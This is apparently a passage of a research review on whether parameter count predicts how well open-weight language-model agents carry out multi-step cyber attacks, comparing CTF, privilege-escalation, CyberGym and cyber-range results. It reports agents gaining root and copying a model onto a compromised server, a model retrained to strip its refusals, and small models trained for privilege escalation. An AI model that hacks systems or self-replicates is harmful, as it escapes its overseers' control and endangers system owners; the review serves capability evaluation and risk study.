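# Does parameter count predict multi-step cyber exploitation ability in open-weight language models?

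## Parameter counts, multi-step cyber tests and what "predict" means

Open-weight language models are models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They range from under 2 billion parameters to nearly 3 trillion, and their names often include the size. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has about 8 billion. Security researchers have tested many of these models as attackers on practice systems, where the model has to find and exploit weaknesses over a series of steps. Some models complete long sequences of steps, while others fail at the beginning. The question is how much of that difference parameter count explains.

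*Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (2026) notes that models under roughly 10 billion parameters run on a single consumer graphics card, whereas the largest open-weight families need data-centre hardware. If only large models were good at multi-step attacks, hardware prices would limit access to that skill for small firms testing their own defences as much as for intruders.

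### Total and active parameters

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It turns every token into a list of numbers, passes the numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The parameters are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. They start out more or less random, and training adjusts them so that the predictions better match the training text.

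*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from large collections. In post-training, developers adapt it to particular uses, either with worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) or by letting it attempt tasks and reinforcing what succeeded (reinforcement learning). Post-training changes the values of the parameters but usually not their number, so two models with the same parameter count can differ greatly in skill.

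In a dense model, practically every parameter takes part in processing every token, and one count is enough. A mixture-of-experts model needs two. Where a dense model has one large block of parameters in a layer (the feed-forward block), a mixture-of-experts model has several parallel blocks, the experts, and a small component called the router scores them afresh for each token. Only the few experts with the highest scores do any work. In the notation of *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), the layer turns a token's representation *h* into

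*y* = Σ *gᵢ*(*h*) · *Eᵢ*(*h*), summed over the *k* top-scoring experts,

where *Eᵢ* is an expert and *gᵢ* the weight that the router attaches to it. The remaining experts sit in memory and contribute nothing to that token, though the next token may well go to them.

*Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) separates total parameters, which are all those in the network, from active parameters, which are those in the selected experts plus the parts that every token uses. Mixtral-8x7B, for example, has eight experts per layer and uses two of them per token. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) reports 47 billion total and about 13 billion active parameters for it. The total is lower than the 8 × 7 = 56 billion suggested by the name because the experts share the rest of the network. The two counts also give a rough estimate of the size of the shared part and of each expert. If the shared part has *s* billion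 parameters and each expert has *e* billion across all layers, then *s* + 8*e* = 47 and *s* + 2*e* = 13, so *e* is about 5.7 and *s* is about 1.7.

Mixtral is larger than a dense 30-billion-parameter model by total parameter count, but not by active count. Memory needs grow with the total count, while computation per token and much of the training compute (the number of calculations that go into training) grow with the active count. Neither count reflects precision, so rounding a model's parameters to save memory leaves both unchanged. In *LLMs as Hackers*, Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023) ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 with each parameter rounded to 4 bits so that it would fit in 40 gigabytes of graphics memory.

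### From model to agent

A language model on its own only produces text. To act on a computer, it needs a harness, the software that gives the model its prompt, tools and memory and runs its commands. In Normann and colleagues' description, the harness also resets the test machine between attempts and records everything that happened. The model and harness together make up an agent.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) breaks the agent's work into a cycle of act, execute and update. The model reads its memory, which holds the task description and the last three exchanges, and writes a response containing a command. The harness runs the command on an isolated machine and adds the output to the memory. The cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit.

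Harness design affects the score. The harness of Happe and colleagues can show the model its past commands and their output, cut to a fixed length, or a short list of facts that the model rewrites after each command. The harness of Normann and colleagues sends a reminder when a response contains no command, so that the attempt does not stall. They also warn that when the harness changes between training and testing, a failure may come from the mismatch and be weak evidence about the model's ability.

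The limits on each attempt differ even more. Happe and colleagues capped attempts at 60 steps. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) allowed 40 turns. The self-funded tests in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) allowed 15 or 25 tool calls, depending on the tasks. Other evaluators set a token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write in one attempt. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports budgets of up to 50 million tokens for its harder single tasks and 100 million for simulated networks. A success rate from one of these set-ups does not carry over to another, even for the same model on the same task.

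### Flags, root access and simulated networks

Most published scores come from capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs). The task's author hides a string, the flag, behind one or more weaknesses, and recovering it solves the task. A program can check the answer, which *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) lists among the format's main advantages. Three collections of tasks appear repeatedly in the literature. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) took its tasks from picoCTF, a teaching site, *NYU CTF Bench* used New York University's annual student competition, and Zhang and colleagues used four professional-level contests. The levels below follow Zhuo and colleagues, and the human times follow Peters.

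| Collection | Level | Tasks | Human time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | High school | 100 | 10 seconds to 10 minutes |
| NYU CTF Bench | University | 200 | 2 minutes to 6 hours |
| Cybench | Professional | 40 | 2 minutes to 25 hours |

Only the Cybench times come from competition records, which show how long the first successful team took. Peters estimated the other times with help from a language model, using a sample of 50 tasks for NYU CTF Bench. The task counts also vary slightly, as Zhuo and colleagues tested on 91 of the InterCode tasks and 192 of the NYU tasks.

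The usual score is Pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt. Some evaluators report Pass@3, which counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. A model with a 30% chance of solving each task on every attempt would score about 30% on Pass@1 and 66% on Pass@3. Scores from single attempts are also noisy, and on a set of 40 tasks, one lucky solve adds 2.5 percentage points. In Peters's test, the lightweight o4-mini scored slightly higher than two larger flagship models, but he attributed the ranking to chance because each model had tried each task only once.

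CTFs can take many steps, but Zhang and colleagues concede that each one typically exercises a single skill in a self-contained setting. They split their tasks into subtasks to give partial credit. A model that answers four of a task's five intermediate questions scores 0.8 on subtasks, though it might never reach the flag without the subtasks to guide it.

Privilege-escalation suites test one stage of a real intrusion. The attacker already has a limited account on a machine and wants full administrative control, which on Linux means becoming the user "root". Happe and colleagues built twelve virtual machines, each secure except for one planted weakness, and gave a professional penetration tester with seven years' experience about five minutes on each. The tester took over nine of the twelve (75%), and eleven after receiving hints. Normann and colleagues reused the twelve scenarios with stricter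 scoring. They check each attempt using a random secret in a file that only root can read. Every model gets ten attempts per scenario, and its score is the share of attempts that reach root within a fixed number of rounds. The repetition is needed because, in a single pass through twelve machines, each machine changes the score by more than eight percentage points.

The tests closest to an actual attack are cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the attack must pass through a sequence of dependent steps. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai et al., 2026) argues that CTFs leave out finding what is exposed, gaining a first foothold, gathering information inside the network and moving from machine to machine. Its eight ranges contain 156 internal hosts, and the agent starts with only an entry address, with a map of the network as well, or with the map and pointers to known weaknesses. The best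 of six frontier systems, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, solved 31.7% of the tasks inside these networks, and 46.3% with the more concrete hints. Some of the ranges include decoys and host defences. AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI calls them easier targets than real networks.

Few models finish a range, so evaluators also score intermediate checkpoints, called milestones. AISI does this on "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. The strongest model in AISI's later testing completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

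### Why long chains are hard

Suppose a chain has *n* steps, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, the steps do not affect one another, and a single error ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, *pⁿ*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to ask how long a chain a model can manage. Success falls to a level *s* at a length of ln(*s*) / ln(*p*), which for even odds is ln(0.5) / ln(*p*). For a chain of 32 steps the arithmetic gives:

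| Success per step | Chance of finishing 32 steps | Average steps completed | Length at which success falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3% | 8.7 | 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 19% | 15.3 | 14 steps |
| 0.97 | 38% | 20.1 | 23 steps |
| 0.99 | 72% | 27.2 | 69 steps |

If a model's success rate per step rises from 0.90 to 0.99, it can complete a chain about ten times as long with a 50% chance of success. The two versions would score nearly the same on a short test. If larger models are even slightly more reliable at each step, a long chain should show the difference clearly.

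At the lower end, completion rates instead hide differences between models. A model with a 0.80 chance of success per step finishes all 32 steps less than once in a thousand attempts, and a model at 0.50 practically never does, so both completion rates appear as zero although the first model is far better. Counting milestones helps distinguish such models, but it also compresses differences at the top. Between the second and last rows of the table, the average number of completed steps less than doubles, while the completion rate nearly quadruples.

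Among other things, the formula ignores retries. If a model detects every failure and can try each step once more, with the same independent chance of success, its success rate per step rises from 0.90 to 0.99 and its chance of finishing rises from 3% to 72%. How often attackers can retry depends on the task. Peters calls exploit chains brittle because one wrong step can end an attempt with little feedback about what went wrong.

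Steps also differ in difficulty. If a model has a 0.99 chance of passing each of 31 steps and a 0.30 chance of passing one more, its average is 0.968. From that average, the formula predicts a 36% chance of passing all 32 steps, but the true chance is 22%. Averaging can therefore hide a single hard step that holds up an otherwise capable model.

Failures at different steps are also not independent. Sinha and colleagues asked models to look up numbers and keep a running total, and supplied the plan and all the facts. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step but fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. When the experimenters planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, accuracy on later turns dropped further, except in models that reason at length before answering. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*,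 found a similar decline on synthetic tasks, from 58% accuracy per step in the first third of long attempts to 44% in the last.

Dependence between steps can also make the success rate higher than the formula gives. Suppose half of a model's attempts go perfectly and the other half have a success rate of 0.80 per step, perhaps because the model misread the task at the start. The average per-step rate is 0.90, but about 50% of attempts finish, compared with the 3% that the formula gives. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which measured ten models over 23,392 attempts at general tasks, found departures from the formula in both directions. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, where the formula gives 33%. But the mean across all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, where applying the formula to the mean gives only about 34%.

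A related version of the argument uses time instead of steps. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for every minute the task would take a human, which gives each agent a half-life. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that results from many different tasks cannot show this. If some tasks are easier than others, the attempts that have not yet failed late on are mostly at easy tasks, so the risk appears to fall even if it is constant within every task. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish a real decline from this effect, but few cyber evaluations have many of them.

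The formula is best used to explain why small differences per step can matter so much, but it cannot be used to predict a model's performance on a cyber range from its CTF score.

### Three meanings of "size predicts ability"

In the plainest sense, "predict" means that size and score are correlated, so larger models tend to score higher across all those tested. Outside cybersecurity, Mittal found a correlation of 0.36 between reliability per step and the logarithm of parameter count across six open models from 1.2 to 671 billion parameters. (The logarithm makes every doubling in size count the same.) Squaring 0.36 gives 0.13, so size would account for about 13% of the variation, but six models are too few to distinguish this correlation from chance. The paper also reports average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success over eight steps, although its own geometric law gives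 2%.

Correlations of this sort combine the effect of size with the effects of whatever else varies with it. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* reports that earlier work found success rates of 8–16% for small open-weight models such as Llama 3 8B, against roughly 80% for cloud models such as GPT-4. Those models came from different companies and differed in training data and post-training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to size.

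In a stricter sense, parameter count predicts exploitation ability only if it improves forecasts for untested models when the forecaster already knows their release dates and how they were trained. If larger models score higher only because they tend to be newer, parameter count does correlate with scores, but it doesn't improve a forecast that already uses the release date.

The strongest meaning of "predict" is causal, and concerns what would happen if a developer changed only a model's size. The closest approximation to this experiment is a size series, a set of models from one family and generation that are trained in much the same way and differ mainly in parameter count. Sinha and colleagues used two size series, Qwen3 at 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 at 4, 12 and 27 billion.

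Parameter count can predict ability in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose that ten times the parameters adds 10 points to a model's score, and a year of progress in training adds 20. A new 7-billion-parameter model would then beat a 70-billion-parameter model from the year before by 10 points, even though more parameters would raise either model's score. Conversely, if developers give their largest models the most careful post-training and publish little about it, parameter count will still improve forecasts even if size itself has no effect.

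Statisticians have long complained about this confusion. Shmueli (2011), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, observes that researchers often assume a model that explains well must also predict well, and that the two aims call for different choices at every stage of an analysis. *Regression and Causality* (2020) adds that a regression coefficient has a causal meaning only if the analyst commits to a causal account and checks its assumptions. Which meaning of "predict" matters depends on the user. Someone deciding which new releases to test first can use a good forecast without knowing why it works. A developer who wants to know whether a larger model would be more dangerous than the current one needs a causal answer.

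The main disagreement is over what causes cyber ability. One view is that size matters most, because larger models make fewer errors at each step and this advantage compounds over many steps. Another is that training matters most, especially post-training on tasks where the model has to act, and that parameter count is largely a proxy for training. A third is that the harness and token budget matter most, so the same model may look weak in one set-up and strong in another.

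## The view that larger models do better

Larger models predict text more accurately, which might also make them more reliable at each step of an attack. The main evidence that larger models are better at exploitation comes from capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, where the largest model in a family tends to solve the most tasks.

### From better predictions to completed tasks

Developers track pretraining with the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token in a text. A loss of 2.0 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 0.14 (*e*⁻²), and a loss of 1.9 means a probability of about 0.15.

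A language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as its parameter count and training data grow. Kaplan and colleagues described these curves, called scaling laws, in 2020, as did Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022. Developers use them to predict the outcome of an expensive training run from several cheap ones, as van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues explain in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026).

Training text includes code, manuals and accounts of how people solved security exercises. To predict this text well, a model has to learn something about which command makes sense after a given output, so a model that predicts better might also be better at carrying out attacks.

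But a lower loss doesn't guarantee a proportional gain on tasks. The loss averages over all kinds of text, so it can fall because a model gets better at predicting news articles, even if it gets no better at using a terminal. Van Adrichem and colleagues call loss an imperfect proxy for the abilities developers care about, and cite several studies in which lower loss did not reliably come with better task performance.

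All-or-nothing scoring can also hide improvement, because a weak model can become more reliable at each step and still score zero on the whole task. Van Adrichem and colleagues show a similar effect in Delphi, a set of models with 447 million to 25 billion parameters, all trained with the same recipe. On school mathematics problems, every model trained with fewer than 10²² calculations scored between 0.5% and 2%, while the one trained with 10²³ scored 25.9%. But when the experimenters gave the smaller models a worked solution with half the words hidden, nearly all of them scored above 7%, and scores rose smoothly with scale. So if two small models both score zero on a hard cyber task, the larger one may still be better.

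### The CTF-Dojo size series

The most detailed evidence that larger models do better comes from the CTF-Dojo study by Zhuo and colleagues. They used the same 323 tasks from InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench to test models from Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen3 series and the older Qwen2.5-Coder series, which is specialised in programming. Every model used the same harness, EnIGMA+, with a Linux terminal and a limit of 40 turns.

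Before any cyber training, Pass@1 scores rose with model size in both families. Qwen3 scored 13.3% at 8 billion parameters, 20.1% at 14 billion and 22.0% at 32 billion. Qwen2.5-Coder scored 10.8% at 7 billion, 14.9% at 14 billion and 23.2% at 32 billion.

To compare the two series, it helps to express the gain per doubling of parameters:

gain per doubling = (score of largest − score of smallest) / log₂(size of largest / size of smallest)

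Qwen3 gained 8.7 percentage points from 8 to 32 billion parameters, which is two doublings, or about 4.4 points per doubling. Qwen2.5-Coder gained about 5.7 points per doubling from 7 to 32 billion parameters, which is 2.19 doublings. On a test of 323 tasks, these gains are roughly 14 and 18 more tasks solved per doubling.

These slopes average out uneven gains. Qwen3 gained 8.4 points per doubling between 8 and 14 billion parameters but only 1.6 between 14 and 32 billion, while Qwen2.5-Coder gained 4.1 points per doubling at first and 7.0 later. Qwen3 seems to be levelling off and Qwen2.5-Coder speeding up, so there is little reason to extend either line beyond 32 billion. The far larger mixture-of-experts models in the same test scored 24.5–30.3%, which is below the extended Qwen3 line if they are placed by total parameters. Extrapolating from small models can also fail badly within a family.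 In one of van Adrichem and colleagues' forecasts, a standard curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion model would score near 100% on competition mathematics, but it scored 12%.

The percentages also hide how differently the three collections behave. Converting them back into numbers of tasks gives:

| Untrained model | InterCode-CTF (of 91) | NYU CTF Bench (of 192) | Cybench (of 40) | All (of 323) |
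|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38 | 3 | 2 | 43 |
| Qwen3-14B | 55 | 5 | 5 | 65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60 | 9 | 2 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 31 | 4 | 0 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 40 | 6 | 2 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 62 | 9 | 4 | 75 |

Scores rise with model size except for Qwen3 on Cybench, the professional-level collection, where they are 5.0%, 12.5% and 5.0%. These are two, five and two solved tasks, too few to show whether size helps.

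The results also depend on weighting. The study's averages count every task equally, so larger collections have more influence. If each collection counted for a third instead, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B would tie at 25.2%, because the three additional Cybench tasks that Qwen3-14B solved would offset its lower scores elsewhere. Qwen3-8B would still be well behind at 16.1%, and Qwen2.5-Coder's average would still rise with each increase in model size.

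A larger set of tasks gives the size view more support for the range where Qwen3 seemed to level off. Zhuo and colleagues also ran the untrained 14- and 32-billion models on the 658 challenges that they had collected for training. The smaller model solved 12.9% of them and the larger one 17.2%, or 3.6 points per doubling. The difference comes to 28 tasks, and its make-up is revealing:

| Category | Tasks | Solved by Qwen3-14B | Solved by Qwen3-32B |
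|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 228 | 32 | 50 |
| Binary exploitation | 163 | 3 | 3 |
| Reverse engineering | 123 | 25 | 28 |
| Miscellaneous | 85 | 21 | 27 |
| Forensics | 38 | 2 | 3 |
| Web | 21 | 2 | 2 |

Cryptography accounts for 18 of the 28 additional tasks. In binary exploitation, where a model has to take over a running program through a flaw in it, both models solved three tasks, even though one has more than twice as many parameters as the other. Binary exploitation is among the closest of the six categories to breaking into a machine. But both models scored close to zero, and the Delphi results suggest that a real difference could fail to show up in scores that low.

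### Size and the benefit of cyber training

A larger model might also learn more from the same training examples. Zhuo and colleagues tested models after cyber training, which required examples of successful attacks. To collect these, they took the 658 challenges in the teaching platform pwn.college's public archive, removed any that overlapped with the three test collections, and used software to build an isolated, working copy of each. Two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, then attempted the challenges, sometimes with a published solution as a hint.

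The researchers kept only runs that recovered the flag, and at most two per challenge so that easy challenges would not dominate. This left 486 runs on 274 challenges. They removed the hint text from these runs, then trained Qwen3 at all three sizes to imitate them, using the same settings each time.

A second study by the same team does without working challenges. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Zero*, had a language model play a CTF contestant while another model, which could see a published solution, invented the terminal's replies. They trained models on 9,464 of the resulting simulated runs and tested them on the same 323 tasks. The untrained scores in the two papers are identical to the decimal, so they amount to one set of measurements and *Cyber-Zero* does not independently confirm the slopes. (It labels the older family Qwen2.5-Instruct, where the CTF-Dojo paper has Qwen2.5-Coder.)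 The scores after training are new:

| Series | 7B or 8B | 14B | 32B | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, untrained | 13.3% | 20.1% | 22.0% | 4.4 |
| Qwen3 after CTF-Dojo | 18.9% | 25.7% | 31.9% | 6.5 |
| Qwen3 after Cyber-Zero | 23.2% | 29.1% | 33.4% | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5, untrained | 10.8% | 14.9% | 23.2% | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 after Cyber-Zero | 16.8% | 25.7% | 27.9% | 5.1 |

Larger models score higher in every row. Zhuo and colleagues conclude in *Cyber-Zero* that performance "scales predictably with model size" and that capacity remains a strong predictor of success even after training. They suggest that larger models reason better over long contexts, compose better commands and keep better track of what has happened. The scores fit this explanation, but the study did not measure any of these skills separately.

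The rows are also not fully independent, since they share the same test tasks and start from only two model families. Still, within each family, larger models score higher under two quite different kinds of training, and in every row scores rise by about 4 to 7 points with each doubling of parameter count.

The evidence that larger models gain more from training is weaker. After training on CTF-Dojo, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models each improved by 5.6 percentage points and the 32-billion model by 9.9, which Zhuo and colleagues interpret as size and training data reinforcing each other. The models solved 18, 18 and 32 more tasks respectively, so the pattern depends entirely on the largest model. Relative to their starting scores, the 8- and 32-billion models improved by similar amounts, 42% and 45%.

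Gains from training on the simulated runs from *Cyber-Zero* did not consistently rise or fall with model size. From smallest to largest, the Qwen3 models gained 9.9, 9.0 and 11.4 percentage points, and the Qwen2.5 models gained 6.0, 10.8 and 4.6. In a third family, SWE-agent-LM, which its developers had already trained for software engineering, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 16.7 points and the 32-billion-parameter model gained 13.6. The larger model still had the higher final score, at 26.3% against 16.7%.

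### Other families and other tests

Outside these CTF collections, comparisons by model size are fewer and smaller. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* compares the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on twelve privilege-escalation scenarios from Happe and colleagues. A scenario counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. With a plain harness, the smaller model solved one scenario (8%) and the larger model solved two (17%). With a better harness and a one-line hint for each scenario, the smaller model solved eight (67%) and the larger model solved ten (83%).

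The larger model had almost nine times as many parameters but led by only one or two scenarios in each condition. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the standard 8-billion-parameter model refused some requests and the experimenters replaced it with a version retrained to remove the refusals. The paper also describes an earlier study, AutoAttacker, in which Llama 2 solved no tasks at either 7 or 70 billion parameters.

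In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3.5, a model series released in 2026, on ten tasks from CyberGym, a collection based on real flaws in open-source software. The agent receives a program's source code and a description of the flaw, and has to construct an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. It can submit candidates and see whether they worked. Each model made three attempts at every task in the same harness, with a two-hour limit per attempt.

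| Qwen3.5 model | Six easier tasks (of 18 runs) | Four harder tasks (of 12 runs) | Total (of 30 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 9B | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 27B | 17 | 1 | 18 |
| 35B-A3B | 13 | 1 | 14 |

The 27-billion-parameter model did best. Its lead over the 4-billion model is 4.8 points per doubling of parameter count, close to the CTF slopes, although with so few runs the agreement may be luck. Performance did not rise steadily with size. The 9-billion model did worse than the 4-billion one, and the 35-billion model did worse than the 27-billion one, which García-Carrasco and colleagues tentatively attribute to the larger model using only 3 billion parameters per token. On the harder tasks, results differed more between generations of Qwen than between sizes.

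Time limits can make tests understate the value of size, because large dense models are slow. In García-Carrasco and colleagues' tests, the median run on the four harder tasks took 2,777 seconds for the 27-billion-parameter model and 484 for the 4-billion one. They doubled CyberGym's usual one-hour limit because it cut off the slowest models disproportionately. The 27-billion model still ran out of time in three of its twelve runs, while the two smaller models never did. The 40-turn limit in the CTF studies doesn't have this bias, because a slow model gets as many turns as a fast one.

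The same study includes Qwen3.6 at only two sizes, 27B and 35B-A3B, and each solved 21 of 30 runs. A search found no results on any cyber suite that compare different sizes of Gemma 4, Google's 2026 family. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) compares Qwen3.5 models on general agent tasks. Average scores rose with size up to a model with 397 billion total parameters, but a much smaller dense model came close to that model's score.

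### A minimum size

A weaker claim than "larger is better" is that models below a certain size can't do the work at all. Hortea, Romano and colleagues looked for this threshold in *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (2026), testing seven open models with 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They asked each model to write two short programs, one simple and one harder, that an intruder might want after breaking in. The models had to write them in Python and in Lua, a less common language. Each program is a single piece of code, so the thresholds apply to one component of an attack.

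Models under 300 million parameters failed every task. With a plain request, the smallest model to succeed at the simple task in Python had 360 million parameters, and the smallest to succeed at the harder task had 500 million. In Lua, only the 1.5-billion model succeeded at the simple task, and no model succeeded at the harder one.

Above the threshold, larger models did not always score higher. The 500-million-parameter model did slightly better than the 1.5-billion one in Python, though the difference could have been due to chance. The 1.5-billion model was clearly better when the prompt laid out the algorithm to follow, succeeding at both tasks in both languages at least some of the time. The smaller models mostly did worse with the algorithm than without it.

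When Hortea and colleagues split a task into a series of requests, models with 360 and 500 million parameters typically failed between the second and fourth exchange, often because they stopped following the required format. The 1.5-billion-parameter model usually reached the last exchange or the one before it, and failed when assembling the final program. It was also the only model that consistently used error messages well to repair its code. Models may therefore need more parameters to work through a series of steps and recover from mistakes than to write a single program.

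Both thresholds vary with the task, the programming language and the wording of the request, and Hortea and colleagues expect them to fall as compact models improve. The thresholds can already be low for a capable recent family, since the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model solved 14 of 18 runs on the easier CyberGym tasks. They give a reason to dismiss the very smallest models as attackers, but little evidence about whether a 70-billion-parameter model is more dangerous than a 30-billion-parameter one.

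### Gains on short tasks

Most of the measured advantage of size comes from short tasks. Untrained Qwen3-32B solved 28 more tasks than Qwen3-8B, and 22 of those are from InterCode-CTF, the high-school collection, whose tasks take people ten minutes or less according to Peters. For Qwen2.5-Coder, 31 of the 40 additional tasks are from InterCode-CTF. If only the 232 tasks in the two harder collections are counted, the gain per doubling of parameter count falls from 4.4 to 1.3 points for Qwen3 and from 5.7 to 1.8 for Qwen2.5-Coder.

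A defender of the size view can reply that larger models had a greater relative advantage on harder tasks. On the harder collections, Qwen3 went from 5 solved tasks to 11 and Qwen2.5-Coder from 4 to 13, so the largest models solved two to three times as many as the smallest. On InterCode-CTF, they solved only 1.6 and 2 times as many. A small advantage per step that compounded over longer tasks would produce this pattern.

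A model that already solves 42% of a collection cannot triple its score, so score ratios have less room to grow on easy tasks. Odds, the number of solved tasks divided by the number of unsolved ones, don't have this limit. From the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, the odds rose by a factor of 2.7 on InterCode-CTF and 2.3 on the harder collections. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the factors were 4.1 and 3.4. By this measure, size helps no more on harder tasks than on easier ones, so the data are consistent with larger models being better in general, with no extra advantage on longer tasks.

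The other tests don't show whether larger models are better at multi-step exploitation. Privilege escalation is one stage of an intrusion, and a model can reproduce a known flaw with a single good guess. In the CyberGym study, 48.5% of the runs that submitted anything succeeded with their first submission. None of these comparisons across model sizes comes from a cyber range.

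## The view that training matters more than size

People who think training matters more than size point to models with the same parameter count but very different training, where the newer model often does far better. They also cite a model with 4 billion parameters that, after about 13 hours of training for a single skill, outperformed one nearly eight times its size. Their case is strong when the training covered the skill being tested, and much weaker otherwise.

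### The same size, one generation apart

The clearest pair comes from Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI systems. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether four Qwen models could break into a practice server, gain root and set up a working copy of a model there. The server had one easy weakness and no defences. The experimenters tracked eight milestones, four for the break-in and four for the copying, and counted an attempt as complete only if the new copy answered requests. The rates below exclude attempts in which the model refused the task.

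| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Gained root | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 9 of 25 (36%) | 0 of 25 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 25 of 31 (81%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 10 billion | 30 of 47 (64%) | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 28 of 48 (58%) | 16 of 48 (33%) |

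Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has the same total and active parameter counts as its predecessor, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, but its rate of gaining root was 81%, up from 36%. The difference in completions could be due to chance, but the rise in root access is much harder to explain that way.

García-Carrasco and colleagues ran the same two models on CyberGym with the same harness, and the newer one again did better, solving 21 of 30 to the older one's 14. The dense 27-billion-parameter model also improved between generations, but by only three runs.

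The Palisade results allow a rough comparison between a newer generation and a larger model. Within Qwen3.5, going from 35 to 122 billion total parameters raised the share of attempts that gained root by 28 percentage points. Going from Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.6 at 35 billion raised it by 45 points. The newer 35-billion model therefore gained root more often than the older 122-billion model, which has over three times as many parameters, whether total or active.

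Completion rates, however, rise with active parameters, from 0% and 13% for the two models with 3 billion to 19% at 10 billion and 33% at 27 billion. They do not rise with total parameters, since the model with the smallest total had the highest rate. Success at gaining root follows neither count, as the model with the most active parameters came third of four. The completion rates give the size view some support if size means active parameters, but four models are a small sample.

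The milestones show that Qwen3.6-27B's lead over the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B comes entirely from the handoff to a second agent. After gaining root, the agent was supposed to start a second agent with an empty memory to do the copying. Qwen3.6-27B did this in 27 of the 28 attempts that had gained root, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in 15 of 30 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in 10 of 25. Once the second agent was running, Qwen3.6-27B finished 59% of the time and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B 60%.

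This matters because the models ran in different harnesses, the 122-billion-parameter model in OpenAI's Codex CLI and the three smaller ones in Qwen Code CLI. A harness can make it easier or harder for a model to start another agent. The difference in harness can't explain everything, because Qwen3.6-35B-A3B often failed at the handoff in Qwen Code CLI, which the 27-billion-parameter model also used. But nobody knows how the largest model would have done in that harness.

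The largest model had two other disadvantages. It refused 77 of its 124 attempts, and refusals varied with the wording of the prompt, so the remaining 47 attempts may not be typical. It also had to copy about 119 gigabytes of files, so its higher total parameter count made the task longer regardless of its skill. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the handoff to timeouts during the transfer or to the agent running out of context.

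The rates also depended on the server. On servers with other weaknesses, the 122-billion-parameter model gained root in 94% and 96% of attempts, up from 64%, but completed the task in only 9% and 6%. A ranking of models on one server may therefore not hold on another.

Closed models improved even more between generations. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, completed the task in 6% of attempts, Opus 4.5 in 16%, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in 81%. All three gained root at least 97% of the time, so the improvement came from the later steps. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never completed the task, while GPT-5.4 did so in 33% of attempts. All the closed models copied the files of the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model, so each had to transfer the same amount of data. But Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish parameter counts for these models, so larger size may account for some of the gain.

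### Training a small model for one skill

A new generation of models can differ from the previous one in pretraining data, post-training and much else. Normann and colleagues at TU Wien instead started with one small model and changed only its post-training. They tested it on Happe and colleagues' twelve privilege-escalation scenarios, allowing 20 rounds per run. A round is one response from the model, including all the commands in it.

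| Model | Success within 20 rounds (120 runs) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 40.8% |
| Qwen3 4B after supervised training | 79.2% |
| Qwen3 4B after supervised training and reinforcement learning | 93.3% |
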